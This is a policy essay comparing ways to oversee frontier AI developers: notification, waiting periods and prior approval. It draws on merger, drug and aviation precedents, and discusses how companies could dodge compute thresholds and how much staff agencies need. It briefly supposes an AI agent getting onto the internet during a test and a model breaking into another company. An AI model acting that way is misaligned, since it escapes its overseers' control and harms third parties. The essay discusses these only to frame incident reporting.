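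Merger control comes close to meeting the *Freedman* requirements, because the agency faces a deadline and must persuade a judge. A licence modelled on drug approval would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the company would have to wait through any delay and contest any refusal itself.

### When a duty to report discourages testing

Notification leaves companies free to train and release models, so it is unlikely to chill much development. The greater danger is to candour, because a company that must report bad news has a reason not to look for it. Its engineers may also avoid writing down their suspicions, since a written warning can trigger a reporting deadline or turn up later in a lawsuit.

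Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this problem with a model in which companies can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Suppose a test costs $3 million and is equally likely to show that a product is safe or dangerous. The company will earn $110 million if customers know the product is safe, $92 million if they know it is dangerous, and $100 million if they know nobody has tested it.

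If the company must disclose what it learns, it would earn an average of (110 + 92) ÷ 2 = $101 million with testing. That is only $1 million more than it would earn without testing, so the $3 million test isn't worth buying.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. When a company says nothing, customers can't tell whether it never tested or is hiding a bad result. Say this suspicion reduces any silent company's earnings to $98 million. A company that tests will publish good results and withhold bad ones, so it earns (110 + 98) ÷ 2 = $104 million on average. That is $6 million more than it would earn without testing, so the company buys the test.

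Mandatory disclosure is better once companies have the information, but voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more of it. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra good news is valuable enough to outweigh the bad news that companies hide.

That trade looks worse for dangerous AI models than for ordinary products, because an authority most needs the bad results and many of the people at risk will never be customers. The theoretical model isn't based on data, so it can't be used to estimate how much testing a reporting law would discourage. But the incentive is real, and Arnold and Llerena identified the same one in California's internal-use summaries.

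In the model, the problem disappears under strict liability, which makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Customers then know they will be compensated and don't need to ask about the risk. But a company can't promise to compensate people for catastrophic harm when it doesn't have the money.

### Making it safe to report

The most direct remedy is to require the tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control what companies find out. But regulators can only demand the tests they think of. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. An AI law could require a standard hacking test and regular searches of test records, but a company that suspected some other danger could still decide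 not to look into it.

Lower penalties for people who report their own violations can also encourage candour. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a government can do this without making violations more attractive. If the chance of getting caught is p and the fine is s, someone who hides a violation expects to pay p × s. The government can set the fine for people who report themselves at that amount, or slightly less.

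If an AI developer that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, hiding the violation costs it $200,000 on average, so it will confess if doing so reduces the fine to $199,000. A company deciding whether to break the rule still faces almost the same expected cost. The government saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. The lower fine works only if the government has a real chance of catching companies that don't confess.

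For an AI developer, though, the fine may be the smallest part of the cost. Suppose the same violation would cost it $10 million in lost business if the public found out:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Hide the violation, with a 20% chance of discovery | 0.2 × (1 + 10) = $2.2 million |
| Report it publicly and pay no fine | $10 million |
| Report it confidentially and pay the full fine | $1 million |

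In this case, a company won't report publicly even if the fine is waived entirely, but it will report confidentially and pay the full fine. This supports keeping reports to California's incident portal confidential, at least for the first report. However, customers may then keep using a product without knowing what went wrong.

American aviation combines confidentiality with reduced penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme for pilots and other aviation workers in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and shares them only after removing the names. If someone reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source.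 The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The programme has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will disclose mistakes when they trust the arrangement. That total doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, it can't show how common a mistake is. Most reports also come from individuals who want to keep their licences, whereas an AI company has investors and competitors to think about.

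The exclusion of accidents is still a useful guide for AI. Confidentiality and leniency make most sense for near misses, because the authority might never hear about them otherwise. An example is an agent that gets onto the internet during a test but harms nobody. Once an agent has broken into another company, the victim needs to know, and there is less reason to be lenient. SB 53 offers confidentiality to a company whose report reveals that it broke its own safety framework, but doesn't reduce the fine. Illinois will send incident reports to its Attorney General as well as its emergency agency, which is close to the arrangement pilots distrusted in 1975.

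## How developers can stay outside the rules

Confidentiality and lower fines can encourage a company to report, but only if a rule covers that company. A company may be able to arrange its work, often legally, so that no rule applies. It can also break a rule by failing to report, reporting misleadingly, or acting before a waiting period ends.

| Conduct | Example | Form of oversight that invites it most |
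|---|---|---|
| Arranging work so that the rule doesn't apply | Training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the threshold is 10²⁶ | Prior approval, because staying outside saves the whole wait |
| Failing to report | Learning that a model broke into another company and telling nobody | After-the-fact notification, because outsiders may not know that anything happened |
| Reporting misleadingly | Submitting the good test results and leaving out the bad ones | Prior approval, because the decision depends on what the company submits |
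| Acting early | Giving customers the model on day 20 of a 30-day wait | Notice with a waiting period, and prior approval |

To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine has to be larger than the company's savings from evading the rule divided by the chance of getting caught. The savings below are invented, and the chance is again 20%.

| Duty | What the company saves by evading it | Fine needed to deter evasion |
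|---|---|---|
| Routine notice | $100,000 in staff time | $500,000 |
| Incident report | $10 million in lost business | $50 million |
| Approval that takes six months | $300 million in delayed sales | $1.5 billion |

California's maximum fine of $1 million would be enough to enforce the routine notice, but far too low for the incident report. An approval rule would need a fine above even the European maximum of 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover. Bad publicity would also hurt a developer that got caught, and losing the right to sell the model would hurt it much more.

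Selling an unapproved model openly is also easier to detect than failing to report an incident. Anyone could check the list of approved models, so the seller would be caught almost at once. Companies are therefore more likely to evade approval in ways that are legal or that outsiders can't see. Incidents have no such list, so an authority that receives no reports can't easily tell whether there were no incidents or companies didn't report them.

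### Mergers just below the threshold

Merger control provides the best evidence of how companies respond to a filing threshold. Wollmann studied what happened when Congress exempted small deals, and later researchers asked whether companies also shrink their deals to qualify for the exemption.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, reports about 40% more American mergers than expected just below the reporting threshold between 2001 and 2019. The threshold changes every year, and the cluster of deals moved with it. There was no cluster just below the following year's threshold, or among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt. Coincidence or a liking for round numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

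Companies seem to have kept prices down through the terms of their contracts. Buyers paid less up front and more often promised extra payments if the business did well, which gave them some freedom in valuing the deal on paper. They also tended to pay in cash and to keep the target's chief executive employed.

These deals were more likely than others to combine direct competitors, especially in the same state and in industries with few companies. Rivals' share prices rose afterwards, as they would if investors expected weaker competition. The retail prices that the researchers examined also rose, which is better evidence because share prices can also rise when investors expect more takeovers.

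In a 2021 study of "killer acquisitions", Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed drug projects before and after takeovers, in an industry with about 856 acquisitions a year. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of condition in the same way. After adjustments, overlapping projects had a 13.4% chance of moving forward in a given year, compared with 17.5% for other acquired projects.

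Within 5% of the threshold, deals clustered just below it only if the projects overlapped. Of all the projects bought just below the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those bought just above it. The researchers found no such gap around a made-up threshold, so the small difference in price doesn't explain the result. They estimated that companies bought 46 to 63 projects a year to shut them down.

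*Killing Innovation*, a law review article, offers more innocent explanations. A buyer may keep the best of several similar projects, drop a drug because of a problem that affects its whole class, or put the assets to other uses. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma had tested some of these explanations and found that the pattern held when the target had only one drug, and that buyers' later drugs were not chemically closer to the ones they had bought. The article's point that there is little proof of harm to consumers is harder to answer, because nobody knows what the abandoned drugs would have done for patients.

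The evidence that companies avoid the threshold is stronger than the evidence about harm. They avoid it even though most reported deals face only some paperwork and a wait of 30 days or less. An approval process lasting months would give companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

A threshold can also miss important deals when nobody is trying to avoid it. For mid-sized deals, the American filing test depends on the assets in a company's accounts, and accounting rules leave out most of the value of research, software and know-how. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) found in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* that thousands of acquisitions had gone unreported as a result. A compute threshold has the same weakness if a model's abilities come increasingly from something it doesn't measure.

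### Hidden payments and early closing

Arranging a deal to avoid a merger filing can be illegal. In July 2024 the heart-device company Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech. JC Medical was the only competitor to JenaValve, which the FTC later stopped Edwards from buying. Edwards agreed to pay $115 million plus later milestone payments, when the threshold for filing was $119.5 million. It also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. The FTC alleged that the companies had split a single payment in two to avoid review. In July 2026 Edwards and Genesis agreed to pay $12 million, a record for failing to file, without admitting wrongdoing.

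The filing rules disregard any "avoidance device", according to the National Law Review, so a company can't escape the duty to file by splitting the price. An AI law could include a similar clause, but it would be harder to enforce. Edwards had little reason to pay $25 million separately except to avoid filing, whereas a developer can nearly always say that it trained a smaller model because smaller models are cheaper to run.

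The FTC found the purchase only while investigating the JenaValve deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Obtains Record US$12 Million Penalty*. The agency might never have noticed it if Edwards hadn't also tried to buy the other competitor. Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) adds that the case involved non-voting shares, which are common in "acquihires". In these deals, a company hires a start-up's staff, buys non-voting shares and licenses its technology, traditionally without having to file.

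Companies that do file sometimes act too early. The three oil companies that settled with the FTC in January 2025 had allegedly broken the waiting rules for 94 days, according to Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record USD5.68 Million Gun-Jumping Penalty*. The penalty works out at about $60,000 a day. The buyers and the seller split it equally, so each side had a reason to restrain the other.

European fines are much larger. The telecoms company Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal in 2014 and notified the European Commission in February 2015. The Commission cleared the deal that April on condition that Altice sell its existing Portuguese subsidiaries. Three years later it fined Altice €124.5 million for acting before it had permission, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2023). The EU's highest court upheld separate fines for failing to notify and failing to wait, but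 reduced the first by €3.1 million (White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A*). Clearance didn't excuse the early start, and an AI law could likewise punish a developer for releasing a model early even if the model later turned out to be safe.

In 2023 the Commission imposed its largest fine of this kind on the gene-sequencing company Illumina, for completing its purchase of GRAIL during the review. The fine was €432 million, or 10% of Illumina's worldwide turnover (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). The deal was below the usual thresholds, and in September 2024 the court ruled that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction to review it. That ruling also ended the fine, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. A government that wants the power to call in models below a compute threshold should write it clearly into law, as the EU's AI Act does.

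Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as releasing a model early. The American government agreed to let about 20 customers use GPT-5.6 while government testing was still under way. If the law required a waiting period before release, a developer might call a much larger group "testers" to give them access before it ended.

### Why training compute is a weakening measure

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* applies Goodhart's law to compute thresholds. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Even without deliberate avoidance, the link between training compute and a model's ability is weakening.

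**Later-stage training.** *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pre-training used to take about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers thought later stages took 10–20%, largely because companies were teaching models to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train stays below California's threshold if later stages make up 1% of the total, which is then about 9.1 × 10²⁵. At 20%, the total is 11.25 × 10²⁵ and the law applies.

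California counts this later training, but it is still unclear whether some other compute counts. A developer may have used a great deal of compute to generate training data with another model, or to rerun part of the training after a failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies could count compute in whichever way keeps them just below a threshold, and that states with similar laws could reach different conclusions about the same model.

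Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and keep much of the large model's ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep capable models below the threshold. It also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so a company that starts from another developer's published weights may need very little compute of its own.

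**Computation at the time of use.** Many models do better if they can reason for longer or try a problem several times. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation during use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation, though developers are quickly increasing the amount that models can use well. Regulators can't simply count this computation toward the threshold, because it depends on how much customers later choose to use. The paper instead suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of computation.

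Small models have already outperformed larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But nobody has shown that a developer kept a model small to avoid a rule. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart could detect avoidance statistically because they had thousands of mergers to compare, and there are too few frontier models for a similar test.

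The problem is also smaller for the most powerful models of the next few years, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to pass today's thresholds anyway. Caputo (2025) predicted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the problem would be more serious if larger pre-training runs stopped producing better models, because many more companies could then compete at the frontier and regulators would struggle to keep track of them. For now, a compute threshold is still a reasonable way to find the leading developers, but it can't be relied on to find every dangerous model.

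### Updates, internal use and moving abroad

A developer can also present a new model as an update. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that under the European rules, the company itself decides whether a change is "material" enough to require a new assessment. California and New York don't define which changes to an internal system require new disclosures between regular reports.

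Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model's capabilities have changed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network in less than half the time GPT-6 Astra took, though its name suggests a modest revision. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the name to avoid a duty. But under prior approval, whether a model is labeled as new or as a revision could determine whether the company waits months or releases it the same day.

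The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This measurable boundary leaves less room for argument than the word "material", but it has the weaknesses of any compute threshold. The boundary matters less under a reporting rule, because an unnecessary report is only a small burden.

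A company can use its best model internally to write code and design experiments, without ever releasing it, while selling a weaker one. Kwon and Casper note that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than the versions customers get. Internal models also change continuously, so there may be no release date to trigger an approval rule.

Laws differ in how far they cover internal use of AI. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of the risks from internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that in the EU's AI Act, "placing on the market" refers to external release, while "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper therefore read the Act as covering most internal use, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers the question open. The Artificial Intelligence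 Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would have left the largest gap. According to Kwon and Casper, its penalties applied only to external release, and officials could demand a company's code and weights only if they already knew which company to ask.

Companies' internal use of powerful models is well documented, but the claim that they will keep models internal to avoid regulation is only a prediction. They have commercial reasons to keep models internal, though doing so also loses them sales. Still, if approval took six months, a developer that meanwhile used its model to speed up its own research would get much of the benefit before the regulator decided.

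Relocation is the least documented form of avoidance. No frontier developer is known to have moved a training run abroad to escape an AI safety rule. The nearest precedent is in medicine. After the United States tightened its drug rules in 1962, companies introduced more new drugs in Britain first. A training rule is easier to escape by relocating than a release rule, because a company that trains in another country still has to comply with European law if it wants to sell the model in Europe.

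Developers may eventually be able to hide training without leaving the country. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored computing clusters and if models below the threshold are safe. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading a training run across many small clusters. The paper suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, though it accepts that skilled developers might evade this monitoring. These remedies would also subject many ordinary computer owners to surveillance or new limits.

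### Making evasion harder

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever models they make. A company could no longer avoid the law by keeping one model small, calling it an update or using it internally. The American state laws only partly follow this approach, because they combine a revenue test with a compute threshold, so they don't cover a high-revenue developer of smaller models.

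A spending threshold is mainly useful for a reporting duty, because an authority can ask a whole company what it is doing, while an approval rule still has to specify which models need permission. The merger evidence is also a reason for caution, since spending is an accounting figure that companies can adjust. A law would at least have to combine the spending of affiliated companies, and it would still miss a small firm that fine-tuned a powerful open model.

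Reports from cloud providers would help enforce both notification and approval rules. Providers could check who their customers are and tell the authority about very large jobs, which could expose unreported or unapproved training runs. Belfield suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part in the regulatory scheme, which would also make relocation less attractive if chip-exporting countries cooperated. But cloud reports would reveal little about incidents, and a company such as Google, which runs its own data centres, would be reporting on itself.

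Models in use are harder to monitor than training runs, which are few and long. Customers send huge numbers of small requests, and checking them raises privacy problems. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control this use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. That finding assumes that the company cooperates and that users are not exceptionally skilled. None of the 20 would be adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

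Whistleblower protection matters most for reporting duties, because employees may be the only people who know that a company ignored an incident or substantially changed an internal model, and no cloud record would show it. Whistleblowers can also help an approval system by exposing misleading submissions. Someone inside Merrell, for instance, could have told the FDA that the company's list of thalidomide investigators was far from complete. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the version of New York's law they examined in January 2026. California's protections cover only some employees, so others who learn of a violation may still be afraid to report it.

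Audits help enforce both kinds of rule, mainly by catching misleading reports. An auditor could compare a developer's incident reports with its test records, or check that the model on sale is the one the authority approved. It could also review the developer's compute figures and its reasons for calling a release an update. These checks require more access than a review of published documents. An annual audit would come too late to stop most early releases, though the prospect of one might discourage them.

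Penalties scaled to revenue matter most for prior approval, because companies save so much by avoiding it. European merger law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Vivendi now faces a fine of up to that maximum over claims that it took control of the publisher Lagardère too early, according to Euronext's *Vivendi hit with additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026). The company in the example has $20 billion in turnover, so its maximum fine would be $2 billion, enough to make evasion unprofitable. For start-ups with little revenue, the rules also need a fixed minimum fine, though even that may not deter a company that expects to run out of money anyway.

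Better detection can partly replace higher fines. If cloud reports, whistleblowers and audits raised the chance of catching the company from 20% to 60%, the fine needed to deter it from evading a six-month approval process would fall from $1.5 billion to $500 million. The current European maximum fine of 3% of turnover would then be enough.

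## What the agency must be able to do

Cloud reports, audits and whistleblowers help only if someone at the agency can follow up on them. That takes staff who can evaluate a model, access to the model, secure computers to run it on, money, legal power and time. Each form of oversight needs a different mix of these, and each fails in a different way when the agency has too little.

| | After-the-fact notification | Notice with a waiting period | Prior approval |
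|---|---|---|---|
| People | Investigators who can tell which reports matter | Screeners for every notice, testers for a few models | Testers for every model |
| Access and computing | Records of what happened | The unreleased model, before the deadline | The unreleased model, for as long as the review lasts |
| Legal power | To demand records and order a fix | To stop the release before the deadline | To refuse, and later to withdraw approval |
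| Time | Short, if harm is still spreading | Fixed by law | As long as the workload requires |
| Result of understaffing | Reports go unread | Models go out unexamined | Safe models wait in a queue |

The table omits money because every form of oversight needs it, though in very different amounts. Advance notice without a waiting period needs roughly what after-the-fact notification does, plus someone who can understand a training plan before the run starts.

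### Fees, deadlines and hurried decisions

A government can give a slow approval office more money and a timetable, as Congress did with the FDA in 1992. It let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drug applications, and in return the agency promised to decide most standard applications within 12 months (later ten) and urgent ones within six. A missed deadline doesn't approve the drug automatically, but the fees expire unless Congress renews them every five years, so the agency has a strong reason to be punctual.

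The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had taken away no more than 56,000. Long queues are therefore avoidable under prior approval, since much of the FDA's queue disappeared once the agency had money for more staff.

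The deadlines may have made approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

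FDA officials replied that the study's data contained errors and that their own analysis found no statistically significant difference. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected the data but maintained that the link existed. A larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 found the link again, as did Downing and colleagues in 2017. I think the pattern is probably real, but its cause is less clear. Reviewers may hurry as the deadline approaches, or doubtful drugs may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline anyway.

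An AI authority that must decide within a fixed number of days should expect to decide its hardest cases last, when it has the least time left to consider them.

### Thousands of reviewers or a few hundred

Before the government cut staff in 2025, the FDA's fee-supported drug programme had more than 4,000 full-time staff and received roughly 150 new drug applications a year. That is at least 27 staff-years per application, although the same people also oversee trials, label changes and side effects.

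The two merger agencies have at most about 1,500 people working on all competition matters. If they all worked only on merger filings, each of the 2,006 deals reported in 2025 would get about nine months of one person's time. In practice, most filings get far less, because staff concentrate on the few deals that receive a second request.

Notice with a waiting period saves labour mainly by letting the agency take no action on most of the notices it receives. This works for mergers because most are harmless and an experienced lawyer can often see that from the filing. It would work less well for frontier models, because nobody can tell from a filing whether a model has learned to break into computer networks.

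### Who would do the work

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Fewer than a third as many as the British institute | About $15 million | None |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | €46.5 million at its launch | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
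| Office of Emergency Services (California) | No number set in SB 53 | No amount set in SB 53 | None |

CAISI gets $10 million from Congress and about $5 million a year from a temporary loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for at most 43 people even if CAISI spent nothing on computers. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked it to do.

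The administration has asked for more, though less than that. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

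The agency will find it harder to hire experts than to get computers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in its markup of OpenAI's proposal that testing a model takes much less computing than training one. The main expenses are experts, whom AI companies also want to hire, and computers secure enough for classified work. The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

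Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap between government and these companies, and recruits from the companies bring conflicts of interest and can cause political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

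His successor resigned within months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent leader. According to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics shape the findings. Others think it could bring the centre more money and attention. It may, but a company that fails a test will find it easier to blame politics if the testers answer to the president's staff.

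Legal power is very easy to grant, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists no power over developers among the centre's tasks. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, yet had little influence on the decision. Britain's institute can't stop a model either, but it works closely with the country's cyber agency and gives its results to regulators.

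The June order gave the classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking. CISA, however, has lost a significant share of its workforce and needs about 600 more people, according to Government Executive (2026). IFP notes that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it.

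Europe has the opposite problem to the United States. The Commission has strong powers but a small technical staff. The AI Office's 125 people included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only some of the 125 worked on the safety of general-purpose models. In 2025 the office put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with technical evaluations. In California, SB 53 requires an emergency agency to read reports about frontier models but doesn't require it to employ anyone who can test those models.

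### Was CAISI told to stop publishing?

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use.

Later evidence mostly supports this. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official to ask that publication resume. His letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers cautiously to "reports" of the order. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

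But the halt was not total, as NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated 8 July on a Chinese open-weight model, on 17 July. Officials may have released it because they were more willing to publish a Chinese model's weaknesses than those of American models, though a single report can't establish that.

A general halt makes CAISI's work less useful to everyone else. Outside researchers can't check its methods, developers can't see what counts as a bad result, and state agencies with no testers of their own lose a source they could have used to question a company's report. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and passed them on privately.

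### One year's workload

A rough calculation shows how many people each form of oversight would need. OpenAI released major models in July, September and November 2026, about one every two months. At that pace, five developers would release 30 models a year. I also assume they would make 60 updates a year large enough to need a separate check.

Suppose a full review takes ten people four weeks, or 40 reviewer-weeks. Four weeks is plausible, since CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, but the figure of ten people is a guess. Suppose also that checking an update takes two people two weeks, and that each reviewer has 40 weeks a year for reviews after leave and training.

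Someone must also build the tests. IFP's budget allows about $1.80 for developing evaluations and standards for every dollar spent on running the evaluations and monitoring the field. At that ratio, approval would need about 65 test builders in addition to its 36 reviewers. A waiting period would need the same tests, even if the agency used them less often.

| | Assumed work in a year | Reviewer-weeks | Reviewers | Test builders | Staff cost |
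|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact notification | 30 release reports and 20 internal-use summaries at one week each; 50 incidents at four weeks each | 250 | 6 | None | $2 million |
| Notice with a waiting period | 90 notices at two weeks each; ten full reviews | 580 | 15 | 65 | $28 million |
| Prior approval | 30 full reviews; 60 update checks | 1,440 | 36 | 65 | $35 million |

CAISI could afford the first of these now and about half of the second. Approval would cost about $1.2 million per model released, which is roughly 1% of the $112 million that a training run at California's threshold might cost, and well below the $4.3 million that the FDA charged for a full drug application in fiscal year 2025. If full reviews took twice as long, the total cost would rise to about $46 million.

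Approval also costs only 25% more than a waiting period. Most of the money goes to building good tests, which an agency needs whether it examines 10 models or 30. Lawmakers who choose a waiting period because they expect it to be much cheaper may end up with an agency that can read notices but can't test models.

IFP's weakest assumption is probably that evaluations, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates. The early defeat of Zero Energy, the British institute's simulated network, suggests otherwise, at least in cybersecurity, so the test builders might never be able to move on to other work.

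If the approval agency has only 20 of the 36 reviewers it needs, it has 800 reviewer-weeks a year, and the updates take 240 of them. The remaining 560 are enough for 14 full reviews, so 16 models are still waiting at the end of the year. If the law instead let models through when a deadline passed, as it would under OpenAI's proposed deadline, those 16 would go on sale unexamined. Annual averages also don't show the busiest weeks. If three companies finish models in the same month, the agency needs 30 reviewers for those alone.

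### Leaving the checks to the company

An agency that can't hire enough people could let others do the checking. The FAA does this on a large scale. It authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturers still pay them.

In theory, there is a strong case for letting the company's engineers do some of the FAA's work. They know the aircraft better than any official could, and they are already there when a question comes up. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

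In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 employees that did certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA at first kept most of the MAX's certification plans, then handed most of them to Boeing as the project went on.

The aircraft had new software that could automatically push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but key FAA staff didn't learn the full extent of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in both of the MAX's fatal crashes. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

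So the disaster was partly a failure of delegation and partly the result of a deception that might have fooled an agency doing its own checks. But the delegated staff were also under pressure. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by a House committee, 39% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person who acts for it and limited what the agency could delegate on new, safety-critical features.

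An AI developer's own safety testers would face the same pressure, since they would be certifying a launch that their managers and colleagues wanted. Private verifiers are further removed from that pressure, but they still depend on the client if the client chooses and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that AI safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies pick.

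*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes measures to reduce verifiers' dependence on developers. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a further review.

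These rules guard against financial conflicts of interest better than they guard against incomplete or outdated information. A verifier with no financial ties to Boeing could still have assessed an out-of-date description of the software. ARI's more useful safeguard is probably its requirement that the government always carry out some examinations itself, in every type of risk. This would keep officials skilled enough to notice when a verifier or developer had left something out.

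ARI expects the government to need verifiers because of "volume, not competence". The Institute for Security and Technology replies, in effect, that there isn't much volume yet. With about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner than it could create and accredit a new private industry. The workload calculation supports this, because a hundred people is a small agency, whereas the FAA was trying to avoid hiring 10,000. Delegation makes more sense for routine update checks, where the test is settled and the verifier only has to run it. The agency should decide for itself which updates are routine, because the MAX review went wrong at that step.

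### Learning by reading reports

An agency could start with reports and take on approvals once it knows enough. OpenAI's proposal follows this order and would make evaluations mandatory only after CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. By 1962, the FDA had spent 24 years reading applications under the waiting-period law.

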